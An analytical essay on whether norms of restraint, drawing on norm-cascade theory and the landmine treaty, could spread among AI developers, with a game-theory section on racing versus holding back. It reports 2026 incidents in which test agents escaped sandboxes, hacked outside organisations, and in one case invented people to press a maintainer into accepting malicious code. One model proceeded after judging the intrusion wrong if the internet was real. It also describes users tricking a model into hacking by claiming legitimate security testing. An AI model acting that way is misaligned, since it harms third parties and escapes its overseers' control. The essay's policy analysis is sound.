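# Whether norms of restraint can spread among AI developers

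## What is a norm of restraint, and how does one spread?

A norm of restraint is a shared standard of proper behaviour that forbids something actors could do and might gain from. Armies once treated captured enemy doctors as spoils of war, and a commander short of surgeons would still benefit from doing so. But since the 1860s, when the Genevan banker Henry Dunant and his colleagues campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, governments have expected commanders to treat those doctors as neutrals.

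Scholars of international relations have mostly studied such norms among states. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to announce their own limits on what they will build or release and on what they will allow their systems to do. One such limit is that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, should not break into other people's computers. Whether such restraint can spread from one company to another, and from companies to governments, is an open question. The obvious place to start is with how norms have spread between states.

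### Norms, laws, contracts and promises

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors or liberal states. Actors with that identity must share the standard and think they ought to follow it, so that breaking it draws disapproval. A norm can meet this definition without being good. Slaveholders and many other people thought slavery was appropriate, and slavery could not have existed without that belief.

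A law, unlike a norm, comes from a legislature or a treaty and, at least inside a country, is enforced by courts. The two often overlap, but either can exist alone. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that programmers' strong views about what makes good software have little or no legal standing, and that intellectual property law has long struggled against social norms that favour file sharing. Signing a treaty also does not prove that a state shares the belief behind it. Saudi Arabia, for example, has signed the convention against discrimination towards women.

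A norm applies to every actor of the relevant kind, including those who never agreed to it, and anyone in the community may complain when someone breaks it. This differs from a contract, which binds the parties who signed it and lets one sue if the other breaks it.

For AI companies, the most important distinction is between a norm and a published promise. A promise binds its author, who chose the wording and can usually change it. Finnemore argues that announcing a rule to the world does not create a norm. The United States government publicly opposed hacking to steal trade secrets, but a norm against it began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. By the same reasoning, an AI company's safety policy is a promise when the company publishes it. It becomes part of a norm if others come to expect every AI company to have such a policy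 and think worse of any that doesn't.

Similar behaviour is not a norm either. Ten companies might all keep a model off the market because none of them has the chips to run it for customers, and the first to find the chips would owe nobody an explanation. (Repetition can harden into expectation, all the same. Finnemore notes that much of the internet's basic engineering became standard in this way, without anyone intending it.)

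Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm from a coincidence by looking at what people say when someone departs from the pattern. If there is a norm, whoever breaks it offers a justification, and others condemn the breach. Their example is the American government's explanation, in the 1990s, of why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Because the test separates the existence of a norm from obedience to it, researchers can ask whether the norm changes anything. But the test can miss the strongest norms, because when nobody breaks a norm, there is no breach to justify or condemn. An excuse also shows only that the speaker knows what others expect, not that the expectation has much influence.

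### Emergence, cascade, internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's development into three stages and argue that different people, with different motives, advance it at each stage. They base this account on existing studies and illustrate it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war.

New norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or bodies who try to persuade others to adopt them. Dunant became one after what he experienced at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such people's efforts to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, because material interest explains them poorly, though some, like the suffragists, act on a new understanding of their own interests. Much of their persuasion consists of renaming the issue. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support under that name, because many people value male circumcision,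 but they gained adherents when they spoke of mutilation and violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to speak from and, eventually, governments to take up the cause. In most cases, governments also have to write the norm into international rules before it can spread widely, since rules settle what counts as a breach and how others should respond. Suffrage was an exception, spreading in much the same way in regions that had no such rules.

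A norm cascade is a phase of rapid adoption in which each new adopter makes the next adoption more likely. States that have adopted the norm, international organisations and networks of campaigners press the remaining states to adopt it too. They praise states that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes adding incentives or sanctions, and they publicise violations. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialisation. Governments yield because they want to count as members in good standing of international society. They want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge a government by what other countries say about it. They also want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them.

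The way a norm spreads can change sharply, as it did with women's suffrage. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without that pressure. It took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 for the first twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

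Internalisation is the stage at which actors follow a norm without debate because they no longer consider breaking it. Few people now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Professions and the bureaucracies that employ their members instil the norm through training and habit. Asking about actors' motives makes little sense at this stage, since they have stopped choosing whether to comply. Most proposed norms never get this far, and many fail before any cascade begins.

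### The tipping point and the landmine ban

The tipping point between emergence and cascade is the number or weight of adopters after which a cascade begins. As a rule of thumb, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They add that it matters which states adopt it, because some are critical, meaning that the norm's purpose fails without them. A country that neither made nor used mines, for example, was not critical to a ban on them. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

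Their best-known case is the ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode under a person rather than a vehicle. Canada called for a treaty in October 1996. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban, and in the middle of that year France and Britain, both producers of mines, joined them. Negotiators concluded the text in Oslo on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. That was about twice as many states as had supported a ban in May. The process took 14 months from Canada's call to the signing, according to the Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

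Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that December, but those states had only signed it. Signing starts the process by which a state becomes bound. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified first. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify the following year, which gave the treaty the number it needed to enter into force on 1 March 1999. The difference matters because Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the number of ratifications a treaty requires may serve as a proxy for critical mass. Where the tipping point falls depends on what one counts as adoption. For landmines, the proxy puts it at 40 states in 1998, well after the rush to sign, while declared support puts it at 60 states in May 1997.

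The United States backed the idea of a landmine ban and then refused the treaty, but the norm spread quickly without it. Petrova, who has studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, goes further and argues that new norms can take off because great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states actively push for change. Finnemore offers a compatible explanation, which is that civil society groups led the landmine campaign and Canada coordinated it, and few people suspected them of a geopolitical agenda.

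### Calculation and identity

Political scientists have two explanations for why actors comply with norms. In the first, called the logic of consequences, actors calculate how to get what they want, and they follow a norm when doing so brings them trade or trust, or spares them sanctions. In the second, called the logic of appropriateness, actors do what fits their identity. An official asks what kind of situation this is and what someone in this position is supposed to do, then does it out of duty or habit.

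The same act can come from self-interest or from an actor's sense of identity, and Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating these motives as competing explanations. Norm entrepreneurs calculate shrewdly how to change what other people think proper, and a government may benefit from its reputation for decency. Even so, the two motives should fail under different conditions. An actor that complies out of self-interest should stop when it no longer benefits, for instance when a rival gains by cheating. If it complies because of its sense of identity, it can bear such losses for longer, but may stop when another duty, such as national defence, seems more important.

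### What the account leaves out

The meaning of a norm changes after it is adopted. In her later article, Finnemore describes each application to a new situation as a chance to refine the norm or to fight over it. Ukraine, for example, belongs to the mine ban treaty, but in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty's operation while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not allow suspension, least of all in wartime, and that Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines in breach of it.

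The three stages also run in one direction, whereas norms can decay. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty, the first states to do so. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. The norm still passes the test of justification and condemnation. All five governments justified leaving by citing the danger from Russia, and according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), at least 22 member states expressed deep concern at the withdrawals, as did the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general. The treaty still binds 162 states, 94 of which have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total. But all five countries that left border Russia, which suggests that states abandoned the norm where obeying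 it seemed most dangerous. Lebanon is a counterexample, since it joined during a conflict.

Norms of restraint may also begin to weaken in smaller wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that these wars set precedents, such as the use of autonomous weapons where no agreed rules apply, and that these precedents erode the limits that have held great powers back. The paper proposes this mechanism without measuring it, though the mine treaty's recent troubles fit it reasonably well.

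The most damaging objection is that researchers have studied the norms that succeeded far more than those that did not. Finnemore concedes that failure may be the most common outcome. The one-third rule comes from cases such as suffrage and landmines, where scholars already knew that a cascade had followed and went back to find where it began. Testing whether a third is a real threshold would require counting the norms that reached a third and stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative, and admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict when it will. The one failure they mention is a powerful temperance campaign, which never reached a tipping point although many of the people who ran it also campaigned for suffrage and against slavery. One possible reason they cite is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm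 and the chain from cause to injury is short.

### From two hundred states to ten companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). In China the leading candidates are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Xiaomi (MiMo). The last name or two on either list is debatable, but the total is about ten either way.

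There is some reason to think that the theory extends to AI developers. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and they cite work on norms inside a single country, such as the decline of duelling among gentlemen in the American South. They also note that environmental campaigners have pressed companies directly, as in the campaign over McDonald's foam sandwich boxes. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included OpenAI staff, suggests that particular industries could set their own norms against using language models for propaganda, though it lists this among the unknowns. Finnemore thinks shared expectations are easier to build in a small, like-minded group, but she warns that small groups may end up with separate and competing norms, which is relevant to a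 field split between two countries.

The small number of AI developers is less encouraging. A third of two hundred states is about 67, so no single state in that group matters much, but a third of ten companies is only three or four. In a group that small, the fraction matters less than who moves first and how many others each company waits for, which is the subject of threshold models. Nearly every frontier developer may also be critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because an agreement to slow down AI development could lose most of its point if one capable company carried on. By contrast, each state that gives up mines makes some fields safer, whatever its neighbours do.

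Competition makes this worse. Many of the states that signed in Ottawa gave up little because they had little use for mines. The ten companies, however, sell rival versions of the same product, so one that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. Unlike governments, which answer to citizens, companies answer to investors and customers. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that theories of norms may need refining for AI because networks of programmers who hold no public office have shaped the norms around several AI technologies.

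Companies also do most of their work in private, which makes verification, or checking whether an actor is doing what it promised, harder. Members of the mine treaty can demand clarification from one another and send a fact-finding mission, but AI developers have no such treaty.

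## What would a norm against autonomous offensive hacking forbid, and does one exist?

Autonomous offensive hacking is intrusion into computer systems by an AI agent that chooses and carries out the steps without a human approving each one. The phrase covers at least four acts. A developer might let its agents break into outsiders' systems during training or testing, release a model that will hack for any user who asks, or supply agents to a government for offensive operations. A state might also deploy agents that attack without human approval.

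People who condemn one of these acts may accept another. A company could be ashamed of an accident in its own laboratory and still sell agents to a military cyber command. Finnemore and Sikkink's test for a norm is whether those who commit an act try to justify it and others condemn them, so the test must be applied to each act separately.

### The intrusions of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from a few months of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI issued a joint statement tracing the intrusion to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from real systems, and they had broken out. Hugging Face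 counted about 17,600 actions in the intrusion over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank.

OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own. It described a model as "hyperfocused" on a test and disclosed that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the sandbox and given up. It also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' actions, though METR stressed that its review would be brief and would not look for root causes. Campaign groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

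Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had reached the open internet and got into the live systems of three organisations. In one case, software published by the model Claude Mythos 5 ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic called the incidents a misunderstanding with its outside evaluation partners. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. That is a reasonable but partial excuse. In the Mythos 5 case, IST recounts, the model had written in its reasoning that the step it was considering was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. Anthropic has since reported a fourth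 case, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published its own case on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Neither proportion is a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

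AISI took more of the blame than either company. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no solution within the rules, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It conceded that it should have reconsidered these choices sooner as models improved. But it did not attribute all of the behaviour to the set-up, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

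In the same week as AISI's report, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got into a real website during tests run by Irregular, the outside evaluator in the cases Anthropic had reported days earlier. Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in late September that an agent had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

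### Letting one's own agents intrude on outsiders

Nobody in the cases with a detailed public account claimed a right to do what the agents had done. A developer that calls such an incident an accident accepts the rule and says it meant to follow it. It accepts the rule more fully than the United States did when it defended landmines in South Korea as necessary, since that was a request for an exception.

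Outsiders condemned the incidents, whether or not they were accidental. *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called it "clearly unacceptable" for companies or governments to harm third parties during their tests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) responded to AISI's report with "It happened again" and wrote that the institute had accidentally attacked other companies. These critics held a government institute to the same standard as the companies, which suggests that the standard applies to anyone who runs such tests.

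So some norm already applies here, but it may be an old one. Transformer points out that some of the agents' actions would probably be federal crimes if a human had committed them. The critics may simply be applying the long-standing rule against breaking into computers to the developer instead of a hacker.

The rule may also require little restraint, since OpenAI gained nothing by having its models inside Hugging Face. Developers and evaluators do gain from realistic testing, and AISI notes that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice because they show what a model can really do. According to IST, in every incident it examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and some route to the internet existed. A norm that required real restraint would forbid that combination, which would make testing somewhat more expensive and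 less realistic. AISI has promised to justify internet access each time it grants it and to watch its hacking tests live. So far this is one institute's promise, and it will become part of a norm only if evaluators start to think badly of colleagues who do otherwise.

Which cases are known also depends on who looked for them. Transformer reports that detection took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching old records, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did. A developer that never searches its records escapes condemnation, so a norm that punished only disclosed intrusions would reward carelessness. The norm would therefore have to require developers to look for intrusions and publish what they find.

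### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a written rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for artificial intelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the developers, and Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia.

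The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes clause by clause. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess it. An independent board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

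Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

All five American frontier developers signed the Accord. They make up about half of the world's frontier developers, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink would start looking for a tipping point. But they all signed on the same day, with the president, and no Chinese developer signed. The Accord is therefore better evidence of what the American companies are willing to say in public than of a norm spreading from one company to another.

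The signatories professed only a narrow restraint on hacking. Under the first layer, companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On the more natural reading, this covers only intrusions that somebody did not intend. It could also be read as a ban on all hacking, with "in unintended ways" limiting only the word "access", but that would rule out any offensive work for the government and the break-ins that organisations commission to test their own defences. It is hard to believe that the signatories meant to give those up. The narrower reading does not specify whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, the clause forbids what happened at Hugging Face but permits an attack that the developer has contracted to support. If it is the user's, the clause permits an intrusion that a criminal asks for. The clause would forbid offensive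 hacking in general only if the intention that counts is that of the attacked system's owner, and nothing in the wording supports that interpretation.

### Releasing models that will hack for any user

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, recounts that Anthropic instead gave access to a consortium of organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In June it added another 150 organisations in fifteen countries. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. AISI's tests partly supported Anthropic's estimate of the danger. The model solved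 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a simulated intrusion of 32 steps, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

Anthropic held back a product it could have sold, which is restraint in the full sense. The rule it was following is less clear. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the decision as a voluntary delay. On that account, the rule would be to give defenders a head start, after which anyone could have the model.

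Anthropic's motive is also open to question. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that the European Union's AI Act applies once a company places a model on the European market. A closed preview may therefore spare Anthropic strict scrutiny and the risk of fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article adds that fear of fines was not the only reason, and that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies. Anthropic's later conduct should help show whether it was worried about the danger, in which case it should widen access as software makers fix the flaws, or was avoiding the Act, in which case it should keep the model off the European market even then. The expansion in June fits worry about the danger slightly better, but access is still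 limited to a preview, which is also consistent with avoiding the Act.

Defining what the norm should forbid is also difficult, because users can often trick a model into helping with hacking that its developer trained it to refuse. In 2025 a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state told Claude that its work was legitimate security testing and used the model against roughly thirty targets. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Google and OpenAI have also reported that groups linked to states misused their models. A norm against releasing any model that a determined user could turn to hacking would therefore forbid most of the capable models on sale, and defenders would lose them too.

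A norm against models that hack for anyone who asks would be easier to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this. Transformer reports that the versions they sell to the public have safeguards that limit advanced hacking, while some customers and the companies' own employees can use versions without them. The norm would be harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model or enforce limits on its use. Transformer warns that there may soon be open-weight models that can hack as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's and have no safeguards.

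Judged by the test of justification and condemnation, the norm is weak here, because the company that had to explain itself was the one that held back. CEPA's article takes up the complaint that Europeans could not get the model, and Csernatoni and Pawlak, though alarmed by its abilities, also worry about Europe's dependence on American developers. As long as developers have to explain withholding a model but not releasing one, the norm has hardly begun to form. There would be stronger evidence of the norm if a developer released an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos Preview and its rivals objected.

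The American government has supported this kind of restraint inconsistently. An early draft of an executive order proposed a voluntary 90-day period in which the government could preview new models before release. Trump rejected it, saying he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, and the version announced in June allowed 30 days. Yet by early July an export-control directive had barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, this in effect disabled the models for every customer. A company that withholds a model under such an order is obeying the law, so its compliance is little evidence of what developers expect of one another.

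### Supplying agents for a government's offensive operations

There is much less evidence of a norm when the customer is a government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), to prepare for their models to run on classified military systems. *AI-Cyber Operations*, a Just Security article by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mentions press reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, though the company had withheld the model from the public as too dangerous.

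That would not contradict Anthropic's own published standards. In February 2026, when the defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, the company kept its limits on fully autonomous lethal targeting and domestic mass surveillance, neither of which covers hacking foreign computers.

In August a presidential memorandum ordered the creation of a programme under which authorised private firms will carry out surveillance and disruptive operations in cyberspace against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. Such a group qualifies as a target unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot show a connection to a foreign government, the programme is to assume that there is none. The memorandum rules out operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount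 to a use of force under international law, but it does not exclude the use of AI agents.

The Just Security article finds this worrying, but asks for conditions on how the agents are used, including realistic testing before use, certification by senior officials with notice to Congress, live monitoring, a means of shutting agents down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower set of targets. It treats government use of such systems for attack as inevitable, and wants the United States to lead in using them responsibly. Even the critics are arguing over terms, so there is no norm against supplying the agents. A norm about how to supply them may be starting to form, but it would resemble the rules of a licensed trade more than a norm of restraint.

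Europe might develop a different standard. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American approach that treats frontier AI as an operational asset, and a European one that still centres on regulation and legal restraint. They also warn that contractors may be among the first to use autonomous agents for attack, which would make it harder to tell an act of state from a commercial experiment. But the developers that governments would want to hire are American or Chinese, so a norm confined to Europe would bind almost no one able to break it.

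### States that attack without human approval

States already have norms for their conduct in cyberspace. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on, knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace, or harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents.

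Compliance has been poor. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denied responsibility, while Britain, the United States and other governments publicly condemned NotPetya. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member endorsed the norms again. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the rule against attacking civilian infrastructure still exists. However, a denial is weaker evidence of a norm than a justification, because a state that denies an attack avoids saying whether the attack would have been wrong. Denial is also easy in cyberspace, where proof is hard to obtain.

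Most of the eleven norms deal with matters such as cooperation, human rights online and the reporting of software flaws. Only a few concern what states may attack or allow on their territory. None mentions autonomy, so a state that sent an AI agent into a foreign ministry's email would face the same complaints as one that used human hackers. For example, the Chinese-linked operation of 2025 became famous because it relied on Claude, but it was espionage, which most large states practise and few regard as forbidden.

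There is no visible norm against AI agents carrying out offensive hacking without human approval. The United States' cyber strategy of March 2026 openly promotes using AI agents to defend networks and disrupt adversaries, which suggests that the government does not expect to have to excuse the practice. Another Just Security article describes this as a shift towards treating autonomous agents as instruments of attack as well as defence. Some of the unease comes from inside the military. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber research institute, says that agents are reshaping operations faster than anyone can build the means to use them responsibly. The EU's AI Act, the most developed law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to the agents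 that matter most here.

A complete ban on autonomous hacking agents is unlikely in the near future. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without banning them, and they would be even less willing to give up covert uses of autonomous hacking, such as spying.

Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest two less ambitious limits. One would forbid autonomous operations against civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals or the systems that command nuclear weapons. This limit has the best prospects because it extends a rule that states already say they accept, and because it protects people from direct harm, a feature Finnemore and Sikkink associate with norms that spread.

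They also propose that high-risk uses require a political decision and a documented risk assessment, since otherwise an operator might decide alone or rely on the model's maker. Many governments already require ministers or a president to authorise covert action, so the procedure would be familiar. But a minister who approves an operation does not approve each step. An agent that waited for human approval at every step would lose the speed that makes it useful, and each message to its operators would give defenders another chance to detect it. A state could therefore follow this rule and still engage in autonomous offensive hacking as defined here. A stricter rule would require a person to monitor the agent throughout and be able to stop it, at least where the operation could cause physical damage. States would be less willing to accept that rule, and outsiders would find it hard to tell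 whether anyone had monitored the agent.

Both lines depend on the agent staying within its orders. In its work on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy treats loss of control as a danger separate from deliberate misuse, and the intrusions of 2026 give that concern some support. No one at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. If a military agent strayed in the same way into a hospital's network, the state that sent it would have broken its promise about targets without deciding to, and the hospital's country could not easily tell the accident from an attack.

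## When does one developer's restraint lead others to follow?

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, applies when two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. Whether restraint can spread from one to the other depends largely on what a developer would gain by racing while its rival holds back.

### Two games

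The two games below differ only in the reward for racing alone. In both, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that holds back alone gets 0. The payoffs can stand for profit, safety or anything else a developer values.

| The developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
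| Race (Stag Hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer always scores 1 point more by racing than by holding back. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the developer learns about its rival's intentions. Both developers race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

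The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Let *p* be the probability one developer assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back gives the developer 3*p* on average, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one half. In this game, a rival's visible restraint can change the developer's decision because it raises *p*.

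Developers can sustain restraint even in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they play it repeatedly. If one developer holds back until its rival races, and then races in every later round, the rival gains 1 in the round when it first cheats and loses 2 in each round after that. With these payoffs, the rival has no net gain from cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Dasdan (2025) objects in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that this arrangement requires patient players, a game without a known end and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development lacks these conditions. The objection is strongest if developers expect one breakthrough to settle the contest, because there would then be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

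### Which game are developers in?

Whether other developers follow depends on what they would be giving up. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. This seems broadly right, because a developer should want to avoid accidents like the one at Hugging Face whatever its rivals do, but it can lose customers by slowing down.

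Even a race for speed may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma if the developers fear catastrophe enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models two sides that can each build a superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it either controls its AI and wins, or fails and dooms everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Building alone beats a mutual pause only while the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from doom. Beyond that point the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each side does best to pause if the other does. The switch comes when the chance of doom passes 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

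One reader of the essay replied that a decision-maker might expect victory to bring something close to eternal life, which would make winning far more valuable and raise the crossover. Just above the crossover, a mutual pause is possible but fragile. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is again nine times worse. If the chance of doom is 11 per cent, the essay's assumptions imply that a side should pause only if it is about 90 per cent sure that the other will. If the chance is 20 per cent, being 44 per cent sure is enough.

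Each developer makes its own estimate of the chance of doom, and these estimates differ. A developer that puts the chance at 1 per cent may be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rival that thinks it is in a Stag Hunt. The less worried developer will race, and once the other realises this, its best reply is to race too.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists five things that would make cooperation easier: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, if customers reward a developer that shows restraint alone enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other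 developer also shows restraint is above one third, instead of one half. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 2.5, that threshold rises to two thirds. At a payoff of 3, restraint isn't the better choice even if the other developer is certain to show it.

Turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt therefore requires cutting the lone racer's payoff of 4 by more than 1. Fines, liability for accidents and customers who refuse unsafe products could all do this. Close competition raises that payoff, because a small gain in speed is worth more to a developer whose rival is just behind. Askell and her colleagues expect real companies to do somewhat better than these calculations suggest, because the people who run them care about more than profit. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

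Experiments suggest that a developer that holds back alone may not do so for long. In the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average. An unsafe choice moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1, but adds to the risk that it will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that two companies can expect 59 points each if they always choose safety, and 68 each if they never do, before accounting for the chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 13 per cent, both do better by developing unsafely, so there is no dilemma.

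The experiment found that falling behind makes players reckless. If developers react the same way, one that restrains itself while others race puts itself where restraint is hardest to keep up. But the disaster in this game strikes only the company that took the risk, so the game is weak evidence about dangers that developers share. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models playing the game adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human executives in such experiments.

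### A chain of followers

With more than two developers, the order in which they adopt restraint matters. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His best-known example is a riot, but the model applies to any choice that people make partly by watching one another.

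If six developers will adopt a restraint after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others have, respectively, all six will end up adopting it. The first adopts it on its own, which leads the second to adopt it, then the third, and so on. But if the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first adopts it, because each of the others is waiting for at least two adopters. The six are almost as willing as before, so an outsider who saw only the result would badly misjudge their willingness. This is one reason to doubt any fixed tipping point, including Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third.

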